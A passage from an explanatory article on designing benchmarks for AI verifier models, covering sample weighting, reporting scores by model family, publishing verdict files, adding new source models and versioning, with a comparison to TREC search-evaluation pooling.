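For example, suppose that verifiers disagree about 100 errors and agree about 1,000. The builder keeps all the disputed errors and a random tenth of the undisputed ones, which gives 100 of each. A new verifier catches 50 of the disputed errors and 90 of the undisputed ones, or 70% of the sample. Counting each undisputed error ten times gives the correct estimate for all 1,100 errors, 86%. If the builder had dropped every undisputed error, no weighting could correct the estimate, because the sample would contain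 no information about those errors.

Scores by source should also show how each verifier is related to the models it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports separate averages for a verifier's own solutions, solutions from other models in its family, and solutions from other families. A reader who wants to check an outside model's work can then look only at the third average.

The most useful addition is a file with every verifier's verdict on every item. With it, anyone can leave out a model family, change the weights or calculate margins of error without paying for new runs. But developers can train on published items and verdicts, so a builder may want to keep a second set of items private and publish only its totals.

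### When to add new models

To tell when a benchmark needs new source models, its maintainers can repeat the outside sample described above whenever an important new model appears. Release dates alone are a poor guide. The benchmark needs new material if the model often fails in ways the benchmark lacks, if labellers put many of its failures under "other", or if the verifiers rank differently on its errors.

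Search researchers have used a similar rule. According to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), the previous year's collection was hard to reuse because the judges ran out of time and left too many relevant results unjudged. The organizers simulated removing some systems and derived a rule of thumb for when the judgments on a question are complete enough. They also found that a question stops being useful once most systems return only relevant documents in their top ten. Similarly, errors that every verifier catches don't help compare verifiers, though they still belong in an estimate of how many errors a verifier catches in practice.

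Adding models to a verifier benchmark takes more work than adding systems to a search test. In a search test, the precision of an existing system's top results does not change when the pool grows, because judges have already seen those results. Nelson and colleagues added their 11 systems in 500 random orders on each dataset, and only pairs with nDCG@10 scores within 0.001 of each other swapped ranks. In a verifier benchmark, every new error can change every verifier's score, so the builder has to run the old verifiers on the new items. An old verifier that is no longer available can be compared with others only on the items it has already checked.

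For this reason, the builder should publish each addition as a numbered version, keep the earlier items unchanged and report scores on the old and new items separately. The labels must also stay comparable. Nelson and colleagues fixed the exact version of their judge and recommend that anyone who replaces it have the new judge relabel a sample of the old items. If the two judges disagree, a drop in the verifiers' scores on the new items may come from the change of judge rather than the new models' errors.
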